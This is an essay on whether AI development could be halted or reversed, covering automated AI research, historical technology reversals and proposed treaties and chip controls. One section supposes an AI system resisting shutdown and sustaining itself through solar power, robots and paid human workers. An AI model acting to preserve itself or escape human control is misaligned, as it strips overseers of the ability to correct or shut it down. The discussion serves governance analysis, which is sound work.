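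To train a frontier model, developers have to choose and clean the data, keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and notice early when a training run is going wrong. Some of the knowledge this requires is tacit. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers pay packages worth over $100 million, which suggests they knew things that weren't in published papers. But such pay reflects how much companies spend on computing as well as how rare the skill is. If a company spends $10 billion on computing, a researcher who makes it 1% more efficient saves $100 million.

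Researchers have also written down much of the practical knowledge needed to train AI models. When Meta released its OPT language model in 2022, it published the team's logbook, which recorded hardware failures, unstable training and dozens of restarts. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have described their methods in detail. A future team with these documents and enough chips would have to relearn some things by trial and error, but it would start with far more knowledge than the original developers did.

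AI also differs from bombs and chips in that the finished product preserves the skill that went into it. Someone who finds an old chip can use it but can't easily make another, whereas someone who finds a model's weights can copy them perfectly, run them without knowing how to train a model, and use the model to learn machine learning or write training code. As long as one capable open-weight model and a few working AI chips survived, students could still learn machine learning from the model, even if governments tried to suppress the subject.

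In the 1990s, MacKenzie described tacit knowledge, the skill that experts have but can't explain, as a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. Many AI developers were then trying to write down experts' knowledge as rules, which is hard to do with tacit knowledge. Modern models learn from examples and practice instead, which is more like an apprenticeship. They can acquire some of this skill, although they still lack the hands-on experience of a fab technician.

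### How automation changes the argument

AI models now do a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

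METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model fails half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take, which METR measures on a large set of mostly software tasks. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the longest horizon would reach a full working month, about 170 hours, in less than ten months.

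Those 27 hours apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check, and models are weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a promising research direction is closer to these tasks than to fixing a bug, because nobody can quickly check whether the choice was right. People also usually learn this kind of skill from experienced colleagues.

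People still do much of the work around AI agents. OpenAI says that humans remain central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In earlier OpenAI figures, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, but researchers also gained more computing power, so it was hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

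The work left to humans limits how much agents can increase research output. If agents did 46% of all research work and took up none of anyone's time, researchers would still have to do the other 54%, so they could produce at most about 1.9 times as much as before. Agents would have to do at least 90% of the work for the same researchers to produce ten times as much.

There is some evidence that research has already sped up by about this much at one company. In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.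 According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Automating AI research weakens any plan that relies on restricting researchers. Barnett expects such restrictions to be far less effective once AI can do the research, because copying a model is much easier than training a person. Even if a government persuaded every leading researcher to retire, someone with the right model and enough chips could continue the work. Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before AI can do the research.

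But automated research needs a lot of chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, which is more than most scientists earn. The heaviest use reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. A company that replaces researchers with agents depends less on a few rare people and more on data centres, which are easier for governments to find than talented researchers. So automation makes controls on hardware more important, at least until models can do the same research with far fewer chips.

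Automation could also make human skills fade. MacKenzie describes Gene Rochlin's argument that people who supervise highly automated naval systems may lose the understanding they used to gain from interpreting the information themselves. AI researchers and chip engineers could lose their understanding in a similar way if they spent decades approving work done by models, and people might then find it hard to rebuild AI without AI. That would bring un-invention closer only if all the capable models were also gone. If even one survived, people would depend on it more than before.

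### The physical work that remains

The tests by OpenAI and METR cover work that people can do at a computer. AI also needs people to replace failed chips, fix leaking cooling pipes, repair power lines, and install and service chipmaking machines. An EUV machine weighs about 200 tons, and ASML stations engineers near its customers' fabs to keep the machines working.

Software already handles many faults that used to need a person. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted hundreds of times, but staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times. The system could usually restart the job without the faulty machine, though that machine still had to be repaired. At Meta's rate of chip and memory faults, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 25 such faults a day, and without repairs the owner would gradually run out of spares.

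A well-prepared computer installation can run for a long time without technicians. Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a steel container and left it on the seabed off Scotland for about two years. Six of the servers failed, a lower rate than the eight of 135 in a similar group on land, probably because the container held dry nitrogen and nobody was inside to disturb the equipment. However, these were ordinary servers, which are less demanding than AI chips, and a cable from the shore supplied their power.

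### Could an AI system do without people?

An AI system might resist being shut down even if nobody designed it to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, explain that staying in operation and gaining resources could help a system complete many different tasks, so it might pursue both without hating anyone. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI would necessarily behave this way. One that did would need power, repairs and, eventually, new chips to survive without human help.

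A single copy of an AI could plausibly run for months without anyone visiting, though somebody would first have to build the installation. Thirteen H100s, enough to hold a one-terabyte model, would draw about 18 kilowatts including cooling. In a sunny place, roughly 450 square metres of solar panels, with batteries for the night, could supply that for years, but dust or a failed pump might stop the system sooner.

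A large data centre could not do this so easily. It relies on a grid that needs operators, repair crews and, in many places, a constant supply of gas or coal. Backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that running 10,000 of the most advanced chips on diesel would take about one tank truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 about twenty. Those deliveries would end without drivers and refineries.

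Robots can't yet do all this work. Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, but most repeat a planned movement in a fixed place. The Japanese company Fanuc runs a factory where robots build other robots, and it can operate unsupervised for about thirty days before people have to restock it and deal with faults. Humanoid robots are more flexible, and in 2025 machines from the American company Figure loaded metal parts for welding at a BMW factory. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide that year, roughly one for every six TSMC employees. No advanced fab or large data centre is known to run without human staff.

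Even with many capable robots, an AI system would have to sustain a whole industry to keep replacing its chips indefinitely. ASML alone buys parts from around 5,000 suppliers. Other companies purify the silicon, make the chemicals and mine the metals, and the robots would also need motors, batteries and chips. If people stopped cooperating today, an AI system might keep some existing machines going for months, or a few carefully chosen ones for years, but it couldn't replace them. This limit would weaken as robots improved, and AI might speed that up by designing better robots and control software.

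An AI system would not have to replace human workers if it could get them to help. Cloud technicians already repair servers without knowing what customers run on them, and electricians don't ask what the electricity is for. A system with access to money could pay ordinary companies for equipment and repairs, and some people might knowingly help the system because they profited from it or believed in it. Human labour is therefore a check on AI only if workers know what they are maintaining and are willing to stop.

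People would also have to act together, because if the technicians at one site refused to work, the owner or the system could move the model to another. A 2025 RAND study of last-resort responses to an AI system beyond human control found that the options it examined might not work and could do great harm. Refusing to repair or refuel data centres would be slower than these options but much safer, as long as people realised there was a problem while the system still needed them.

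## How often have technologies been reversed?

Control over chips and skilled workers affects whether people could reverse AI. Whether they would keep it reversed for decades depends more on politics and habit, and earlier technologies provide the best evidence on that. People have given up several technologies after using them widely. Usually only one or two countries did so, but nearly every country gave up a few, such as the refrigerant gases known as CFCs. However, people have never reversed a widely used general-purpose technology worldwide.

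Lists of precedents often mix technologies that people gave up with technologies that they never deployed. Giving up a technology is much harder than not deploying it, because a technology in wide use has customers who would miss it, companies that would lose money and many people who know how to make it. People already use today's AI, so the relevant precedents for withdrawing or suppressing it are technologies that people gave up. A halt to developing better models falls somewhere in between, because people would only go without models they had never tried.

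### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous story of a country giving up a technology comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. In 1543 Portuguese traders landed on the Japanese island of Tanegashima with matchlock muskets. The island's lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, and Japanese smiths were soon making thousands, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a summary from Japan's tourism ministry. Guns helped decide the civil wars that ended with the Tokugawa family ruling all of Japan. Perrin argued that the Japanese then went back to the sword and, after 1637, stopped using guns for more than 200 years.

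*Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer lupusyonderboy, summarises how Perrin thought this worked. In 1607 the Tokugawa government ordered gunmakers to move to one town and get permission for every order. A Commissioner of Guns approved almost no orders except the shogun's, and the shogun paid the gunsmiths even when they had no work. For most of the 18th century the government alternated between buying 35 large matchlocks one year and 250 small ones the next. At that rate it would have taken about seventy years to equip the 10,000 gunners who, by Perrin's count, fought in a single battle in 1575.

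Japanese historians reject Perrin's main claim. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) collects their evidence, much of it from village gun registers. In 1687 peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. The 955 households in the villages of Shiiba mountain had 436 hunting guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. After a peasant uprising in 1637–38, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mostly meant to distinguish warriors from everyone else by controlling who could carry swords in public.

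Japan stopped improving military guns and making them in large numbers, but it never gave them up. Matchlocks remained its only handheld firearm until 1854, long after Europeans had moved on to better designs. Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman think rulers lost interest in guns because the wars had ended, whereas Alexander Astroth thinks the shogunate deliberately shut the industry down. Whatever the reason, enforcement was imperfect. MLIT reports that the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gunmaking and then ran a hidden gun works, which made weapons until the 19th century.

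Both explanations rely on conditions that AI developers don't face. A single government ruled all of Japan, kept most foreigners out and had no nearby rival building better guns. When American warships arrived in 1853, its rulers realised how far behind they were and began to rearm.

Japanese civilians did give up most of their guns later. After the Second World War, the Allied occupation ordered the government to disarm the population. By the end of March 1946 officials had collected nearly 400,000 rifles and a similar number of hunting rifles, by Enomoto's account, and police went from house to house looking for more. Japan banned most civilian ownership that year, and this reversal has lasted eighty years. But it began while a foreign army occupied the country, and the ban doesn't apply to the police or the armed forces.

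### The Ming fleets

Between 1405 and 1433 China's Ming emperors sent the admiral Zheng He on seven voyages to Southeast Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first fleet had around 300 ships and 27,000 men. Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 with three ships and about 90 men.

Then the court stopped paying for the voyages. They were expensive and earned little, the palace eunuchs who ran them had powerful enemies among the officials, and the emperors needed money to defend the northern border against the Mongols. The court also had less need for large ships because it could now move grain to Beijing on the reopened Grand Canal. The state both built the ships and ordered the voyages, so it could end the programme by not ordering another voyage.

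The court had much less success in stopping private merchants, who never gave up ocean sailing. It had restricted private overseas trade since 1371, before Zheng He's voyages, but smuggling flourished, and in 1567 the government legalised much of the trade.

For centuries, no Chinese government sent out a fleet comparable to Zheng He's. Portuguese ships reached China in the 1510s, and European navies later dominated the seas he had crossed. In 2008 China sent warships to fight pirates off Somalia, which many people described as its first naval operation in those waters since the Ming voyages. The episode supports the common worry that if one country stops alone, others will take its place, although the Portuguese arrived about eighty years after the voyages ended.

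### CFCs

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the closest thing to a worldwide reversal of a technology. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

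Governments enforced the CFC phase-out by licensing production and trade. Treaty members agreed not to trade CFCs with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join, and rich countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories. The small number of producers also helped. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's supply and expected to sell the replacements.

When countries phased out CFCs, hardly anyone had to change how they lived, because other gases did the same job in refrigerators at a tolerable cost. The first replacements also caused problems, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut back one group of them, HFCs, because they warm the climate.

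CFCs did make a brief return. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam makers had been using CFC-11 illegally. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down. Scientists caught this because CFCs spread through the atmosphere and monitoring stations can measure them from thousands of miles away, but a secret AI model leaves no such trace.

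### Nuclear power in Italy and Germany

In its case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how Italy gave up nuclear power. Italy had four nuclear plants when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In a referendum the next year, 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side on each of three questions, and Italy had closed all four plants by 1990. A government elected in 2008 called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion, and planned new reactors. But in 2011, after the accident at Fukushima in Japan, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

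Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010. Opponents had been organising since local protests against a plant at Wyhl in the 1970s. An earlier government had planned a slow phase-out, but Angela Merkel's government weakened the plan. After the Fukushima accident, Merkel decided to close every reactor by 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last closures until April 2023.

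The German and Italian governments could enforce these decisions easily because reactors are huge, licensed and have known owners. Both countries also had other sources of electricity. Germany built a great deal of wind and solar power, but it kept coal stations open longer than it otherwise would have, according to WePlanet, a pro-nuclear campaign group. Italy imports electricity, some of it from French reactors. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of Germany's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The savings from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents came to about $0.2 billion.

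Italy has gone more than thirty-five years without nuclear power, though Giorgia Meloni's government wants to bring it back, Coda Story reports. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called his country's nuclear phase-out "a serious strategic mistake" in January 2026 and "irreversible" two months later, according to *Merz Called It a Mistake. Then He Called It Irreversible*, a blog post by Tan, an investor who opposes the phase-out. Merz presumably meant that reopening old plants would be too slow and expensive, since German companies could still build or buy new reactors if the law allowed it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and China and India are building many reactors, so the industry and its skills are in no danger of disappearing.

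The United States largely stopped building nuclear reactors but kept its existing ones, which supply about a fifth of its electricity. Regulators made new reactors much more expensive. Those begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Between 1978 and 2013, American companies began no reactor that they later completed. The halt lasted decades without a ban, but cheap coal and gas made it much easier to accept.

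### Chemical weapons

Poison gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War and injured around a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its production. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. The major powers kept large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other, partly because they feared retaliation.

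The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans possession. It now has 193 members, and an international organisation inspects their stocks and chemical plants. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of it.

Armies gave up a real weapon when they gave up poison gas, but they didn't value it very highly, because gas drifts with the wind, masks can protect soldiers, and explosives usually work better. Some governments have cheated anyway. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017, and Britain blames Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made its own sarin and killed thirteen people on the Tokyo subway. Governments have ended large-scale stockpiling almost everywhere for a generation, but they haven't removed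 the ability to make the weapons.

### Technologies that people held back from using

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* studies why people pass up valuable technologies. It looks for cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly fall on others. Its researchers collected possible cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger completed three case studies, on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

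Only geoengineering clearly belongs among the technologies that people never deployed. The version Heninger studied would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. No country has tried it. Researchers had tried to run two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither went ahead. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, which made funding hard to get, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Without outdoor tests, governments were reluctant to use the method.

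This restraint was already weakening. Scientists published one or two papers on geoengineering a year until 2006, when Nobel prizewinner Paul Crutzen wrote in favour of researching it. By 2009 they were publishing more than fifty a year. In 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund small outdoor experiments. The law remains unsettled, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes even the European Union's approach as mixed.

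Nuclear power belongs with the technologies that people gave up after use, at least in Italy and Germany. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, don't fit neatly in either group. They are a case of slowing a technology down, since researchers had already used them for dozens of diseases before COVID-19. During the pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part, but the first COVID-19 challenge trial came after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that faster trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion. Ethics boards had little reason to hurry, because people would blame them for a death in a trial but not credit them for an early vaccine.

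The main conclusion of AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is that social norms can hold back even a very valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is small. Blocking a technology's use also slows its improvement, because companies usually learn to make things cheaply and safely by making a lot of them. The article's biggest doubt is about who stood to gain. Nuclear power benefits everybody a little through cleaner air, so no company loses a fortune when a government gives it up. But AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. The article also compares the sums at stake with annual AI funding, but its figure of about $100 billion is now far too low.

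Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives a much longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The list draws on published histories and includes any promising technology that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever the reason. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Most of the 31 to 38 countries that considered or started a nuclear weapons programme gave it up.

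Several of Maas's examples are really technologies that people abandoned after using them. One is the electric car, which was about as common as the petrol car in the United States in the early 1900s. Another is the American attempt to cause rain over enemy supply routes in Vietnam. The United States stopped this programme in 1972, five years before countries signed the treaty against it, although Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes. Maas also describes a 250-year firearms ban in Tokugawa Japan, but village gun registers contradict this claim.

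Two items on the list concern AI. In the early 1990s the US military's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines. Maas also suggests that putting early money and hardware into a different approach may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. Both are poor examples of lasting restraint, since researchers returned to neural networks on a huge scale once they had faster chips and better results.

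Maas concludes that restraint is more common than people assume, and that it often comes from domestic politics, bureaucratic rivalry or cost instead of treaties. But he is cautious about applying this to AI. Countries found it easier to drop projects that the public disliked, that belonged to a single institution, or that would take many years to produce benefits and had no profitable uses in the meantime. Many competing companies develop AI, and they sell each new model within months of training it.

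### Bans that failed

Lists of technologies that were successfully restrained leave out failed attempts such as Prohibition. The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks in 1920. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70%. The ban therefore reduced drinking while it lasted, and Prohibition isn't proof that bans do nothing. But it was hard to enforce. Big breweries were easy to close, but anyone could ferment sugar or fruit at home, and criminal gangs made fortunes from smuggling. Voters turned against the ban, and the country repealed it in 1933.

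Music companies had a similar experience with file-sharing. Napster, launched in 1999, used a central index to let people copy songs from each other's computers. A court order led it to shut down in 2001, but by then other programs worked without a central index that a court could close. The American record industry sued about 35,000 people over the next several years but couldn't stop the copying. Many users eventually moved to legal shops and streaming services, which were more convenient. The difference between Napster and its successors is close to the difference between a model on its developer's servers and one with open weights.

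Encryption software is an even closer parallel, because governments wanted to control it for national security. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. American firms often sold foreigners a weaker version, which a French researcher broke in eight days in 1995. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters also printed the program's code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages into a computer. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. The controls had delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by several years, but anyone determined to have it could still get it.

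### How AI compares

The table sorts all ten cases by five features that might make a technology easier or harder to give up. The classifications are rough. "Producers" includes anyone who could supply the technology or carry it out.

| Feature | Yes | Partly | No | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible production | Ming fleets, nuclear power, geoengineering, challenge trials | Japanese guns, CFCs, chemical weapons | Alcohol, file-sharing, encryption | Yes for training a frontier model, no for running a private copy |
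| Few producers | Ming fleets, CFCs, nuclear power, geoengineering, challenge trials | Japanese guns, chemical weapons | Alcohol, file-sharing, encryption | Yes for AI chips and frontier models, no for copies of open weights |
| Available substitute | Ming fleets, CFCs, nuclear power, chemical weapons, challenge trials | Japanese guns, geoengineering, file-sharing | Alcohol, encryption | Partly: people and ordinary software can do much of the work, but more slowly |
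| Military advantage | Japanese guns, encryption | Ming fleets, chemical weapons | CFCs, nuclear power, geoengineering, challenge trials, alcohol, file-sharing | Yes |
| Mass use | Japanese guns, CFCs, nuclear power, alcohol, file-sharing | Chemical weapons, encryption | Ming fleets, geoengineering, challenge trials | Yes |

The three failed bans are the only cases where production was both easy to hide and spread among many people. The two technologies that nearly every country gave up, CFCs and chemical weapons, had good substitutes and offered little or only moderate military advantage. That fits the argument by Matthew Barnett and colleagues that societies can give up a technology if something comparable can replace it. Nobody in these cases gave up a major military advantage while a rival nearby was free to use it.

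By these measures, a halt on frontier training looks feasible to enforce but unattractive to governments. As with the CFC phase-out, there are few producers and their sites are visible, but there is no substitute for frontier training, and countries would have to forgo a military advantage. Suppressing every private copy of an existing model looks much more like controlling encryption.

Each comparison with AI is imperfect. CFCs had a few specific uses, so chemists could look for a substitute for each. People use AI for so many things that no single replacement could cover them all. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied onto a portable drive. The risks of nuclear power also grow roughly in line with the number of reactors, whereas AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case being as strict about AI as about nuclear power would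 still not be enough. It also notes that inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training AI from one that is updating a search engine.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has far more uses, is harder to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it can show why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed giving an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. One reviewed study concludes that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. China might take the same view of an AI halt that froze America's lead.

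AI should be easier to restrict than alcohol, music sharing or encryption, where bans failed. People can't make AI chips at home, as they did with alcohol during Prohibition. A home computer from the 1990s could share music or run the encryption program PGP, while a leading open model needs about a dozen AI chips. AI should remain easier to restrict until better algorithms let people run dangerous models on ordinary computers.

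### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

Measuring how often people reverse technologies requires counting all the attempts, including the failures. Existing lists don't do this, and they are biased in both directions.

Some cases of restraint go uncounted because people forget technologies that nobody built. A weapon that a committee rejected may leave only a few pages in an archive, so it is easier to forget than one that armies used. Maas thinks these omissions make restraint look rarer than it is. Even when historians find an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked, and so that nobody gave anything up.

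Famous reversals have the opposite problem, since writers repeat the stories without checking them. In 1979 Kirkus Reviews described the Japanese rejection of guns as "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Enomoto observes that Perrin's story appealed to people who hoped for a world without nuclear weapons. Decades later, both supporters and opponents of gun control were still citing it. Perrin also thought it proved that a society could prosper without economic growth. In *A Giant Step Back*, an otherwise friendly review, Watt (1979) could not see how it proved this.

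AI Impacts looked specifically for technologies that people resisted, so its three cases can show that resistance is possible but not that it is common. It hasn't yet investigated CFCs or chemical weapons, which its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only as plausible cases. The ten cases in the table have the same weakness, since most are there because they are well known.

A fair estimate of how often technologies are reversed would need a complete list of attempts and their outcomes. Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to providing one, because historians know fairly well which countries considered building a bomb. Most of those countries stopped, but several had American protection as a substitute, and nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Only South Africa built its own bombs and then dismantled them all. A technology can therefore survive even when most of the countries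 that consider developing it stop.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" if it spreads through most of the economy and leads to many further inventions, as the steam engine, electricity and the computer did. AI very probably fits this definition, but none of the ten cases does, which is the biggest reason to doubt that we can learn much from them about suppressing AI.

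Some societies have lost technologies this broad. The Greeks stopped writing after their palace kingdoms collapsed around 1200 BC, and started again about four centuries later with a new alphabet. The historian Richard Bulliet argued in *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) that people across the Middle East and North Africa largely gave up wheeled transport in late antiquity and did without it for more than a thousand years, because camels were cheaper and didn't need good roads. But other societies kept writing and building carts throughout, and neither loss resulted from a deliberate attempt to suppress a dangerous technology. Steam engines have disappeared from most railways, but only because diesel and electric engines work better.

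The lack of a worldwide precedent is only limited evidence that a technology can't be reversed, because there have been hardly any attempts. No group of governments has seriously tried to abolish electricity or computers everywhere, so nobody knows whether it would work. Governments may have left these technologies alone because suppressing them was impossible, or because almost everyone was glad to have them.

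## Could governments enforce a worldwide halt or suppression?

Researchers have worked out in some detail how governments could restrain AI. In 2025, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty to halt the development of more capable models. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, under which the United States and China would slow AI down together. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, wants governments to suppress AI by dismantling advanced AI chips and the fabs that make them.

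### The draft treaty

Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone can use to train a model:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Grok 4 took about 500 times as many, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many.
- Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
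- Smaller training runs would need no permission.
- Nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

Under the treaty, people could keep using the models they already have. Its limits on training computation are below what leading developers use today because better methods will make models trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable over time. The treaty would also restrict research into those methods.

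Inspectors can't count every operation in the world, so the treaty controls chips as well:

1. Within 120 days, each government finds and registers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Large data centres can stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.
2. Inspectors follow new AI chips from the factory to a registered site. Any factory they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
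3. Inspectors check that the chips at registered sites do only permitted work. If they can't tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
4. Members refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If somebody tries to build a banned model anyway, members start with diplomacy and sanctions and can go on to disrupt the project by other means.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 efficiently used H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they could reach 10²³ in only about ten weeks, so someone could illegally modify an existing open model with too few chips to have to register.

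### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Companies would keep training better models, but only up to a limit that the American and Chinese governments would jointly raise. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, development would pause in the mid-2030s, once models were about as capable as the best human experts. AI far beyond human ability would arrive around 2040, ten years later than the project expects without the plan.

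Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually the chips would contain cryptographic software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Governments could use cruder off switches until the software was ready, according to Astral Codex Ten. After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models.

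Some of these rules already exist. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities and submit chips to independent testing, as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China.

The shared off switch would let each government respond to cheating within minutes, but it would also let each government shut down its main rival's AI. If banks and armies relied on those chips, either government could threaten to turn the chips off during an unrelated dispute, for example over Taiwan.

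### Dismantling the hardware

Krueger's proposal goes further than a ban on building data centres. Governments would close the factories that make the most advanced chips, compensate the companies, and get rid of existing AI chips. They would pay people to hand in chips that inspectors had missed, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to watch former chip engineers in case some restarted the industry in secret. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

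This would be expensive. At $30,000 each, 33 million H100s would cost about $1 trillion. The chips might cost less than that, since newer ones offer the same computing power for less money. The companies would cost far more than the chips. Nvidia alone was worth over $4 trillion in late 2025.

The main advantage of dismantling AI chips and their supply chain is that countries couldn't quickly resume building AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The draft treaty leaves the chips intact, so a country that withdrew with a million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

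However, dismantling would make cheating more rewarding. A country that secretly kept 100,000 chips would have a tiny share of the world's AI under Plan A, but could have most of it if everyone else had given up their chips. Its chips would gradually fail, though, and it would have nowhere to buy replacements.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Dismantling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | Stay in use | Stay in use | Mostly stop |
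| More capable models | Illegal, possibly for decades | Legal up to a rising ceiling | No hardware to train them |
| Existing AI chips | In monitored sites | In monitored sites, with off switches | Bought up and destroyed |
| AI chip factories | Open, with inspectors and possibly production limits | Open, with inspectors | Closed |
| Time to restart if the agreement collapses | Days or weeks | Little or none | A decade or more |

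### Finding the chips

All three plans depend on knowing where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the hardest part of enforcement. Governments could track new chips fairly easily because so few factories make them, and could monitor registered chips individually. If an agreement also has to cover small clusters, the search for hidden chips becomes much harder, with little effect on the other two tasks.

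Governments could start tracing AI chips through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to a particular company. Another 1.1 million are in China. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies that a government could identify, which leaves about a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Plan A expects governments to trace 98.5%. That is plausible, since governments can demand records that outside researchers never see, but nobody has tried it.

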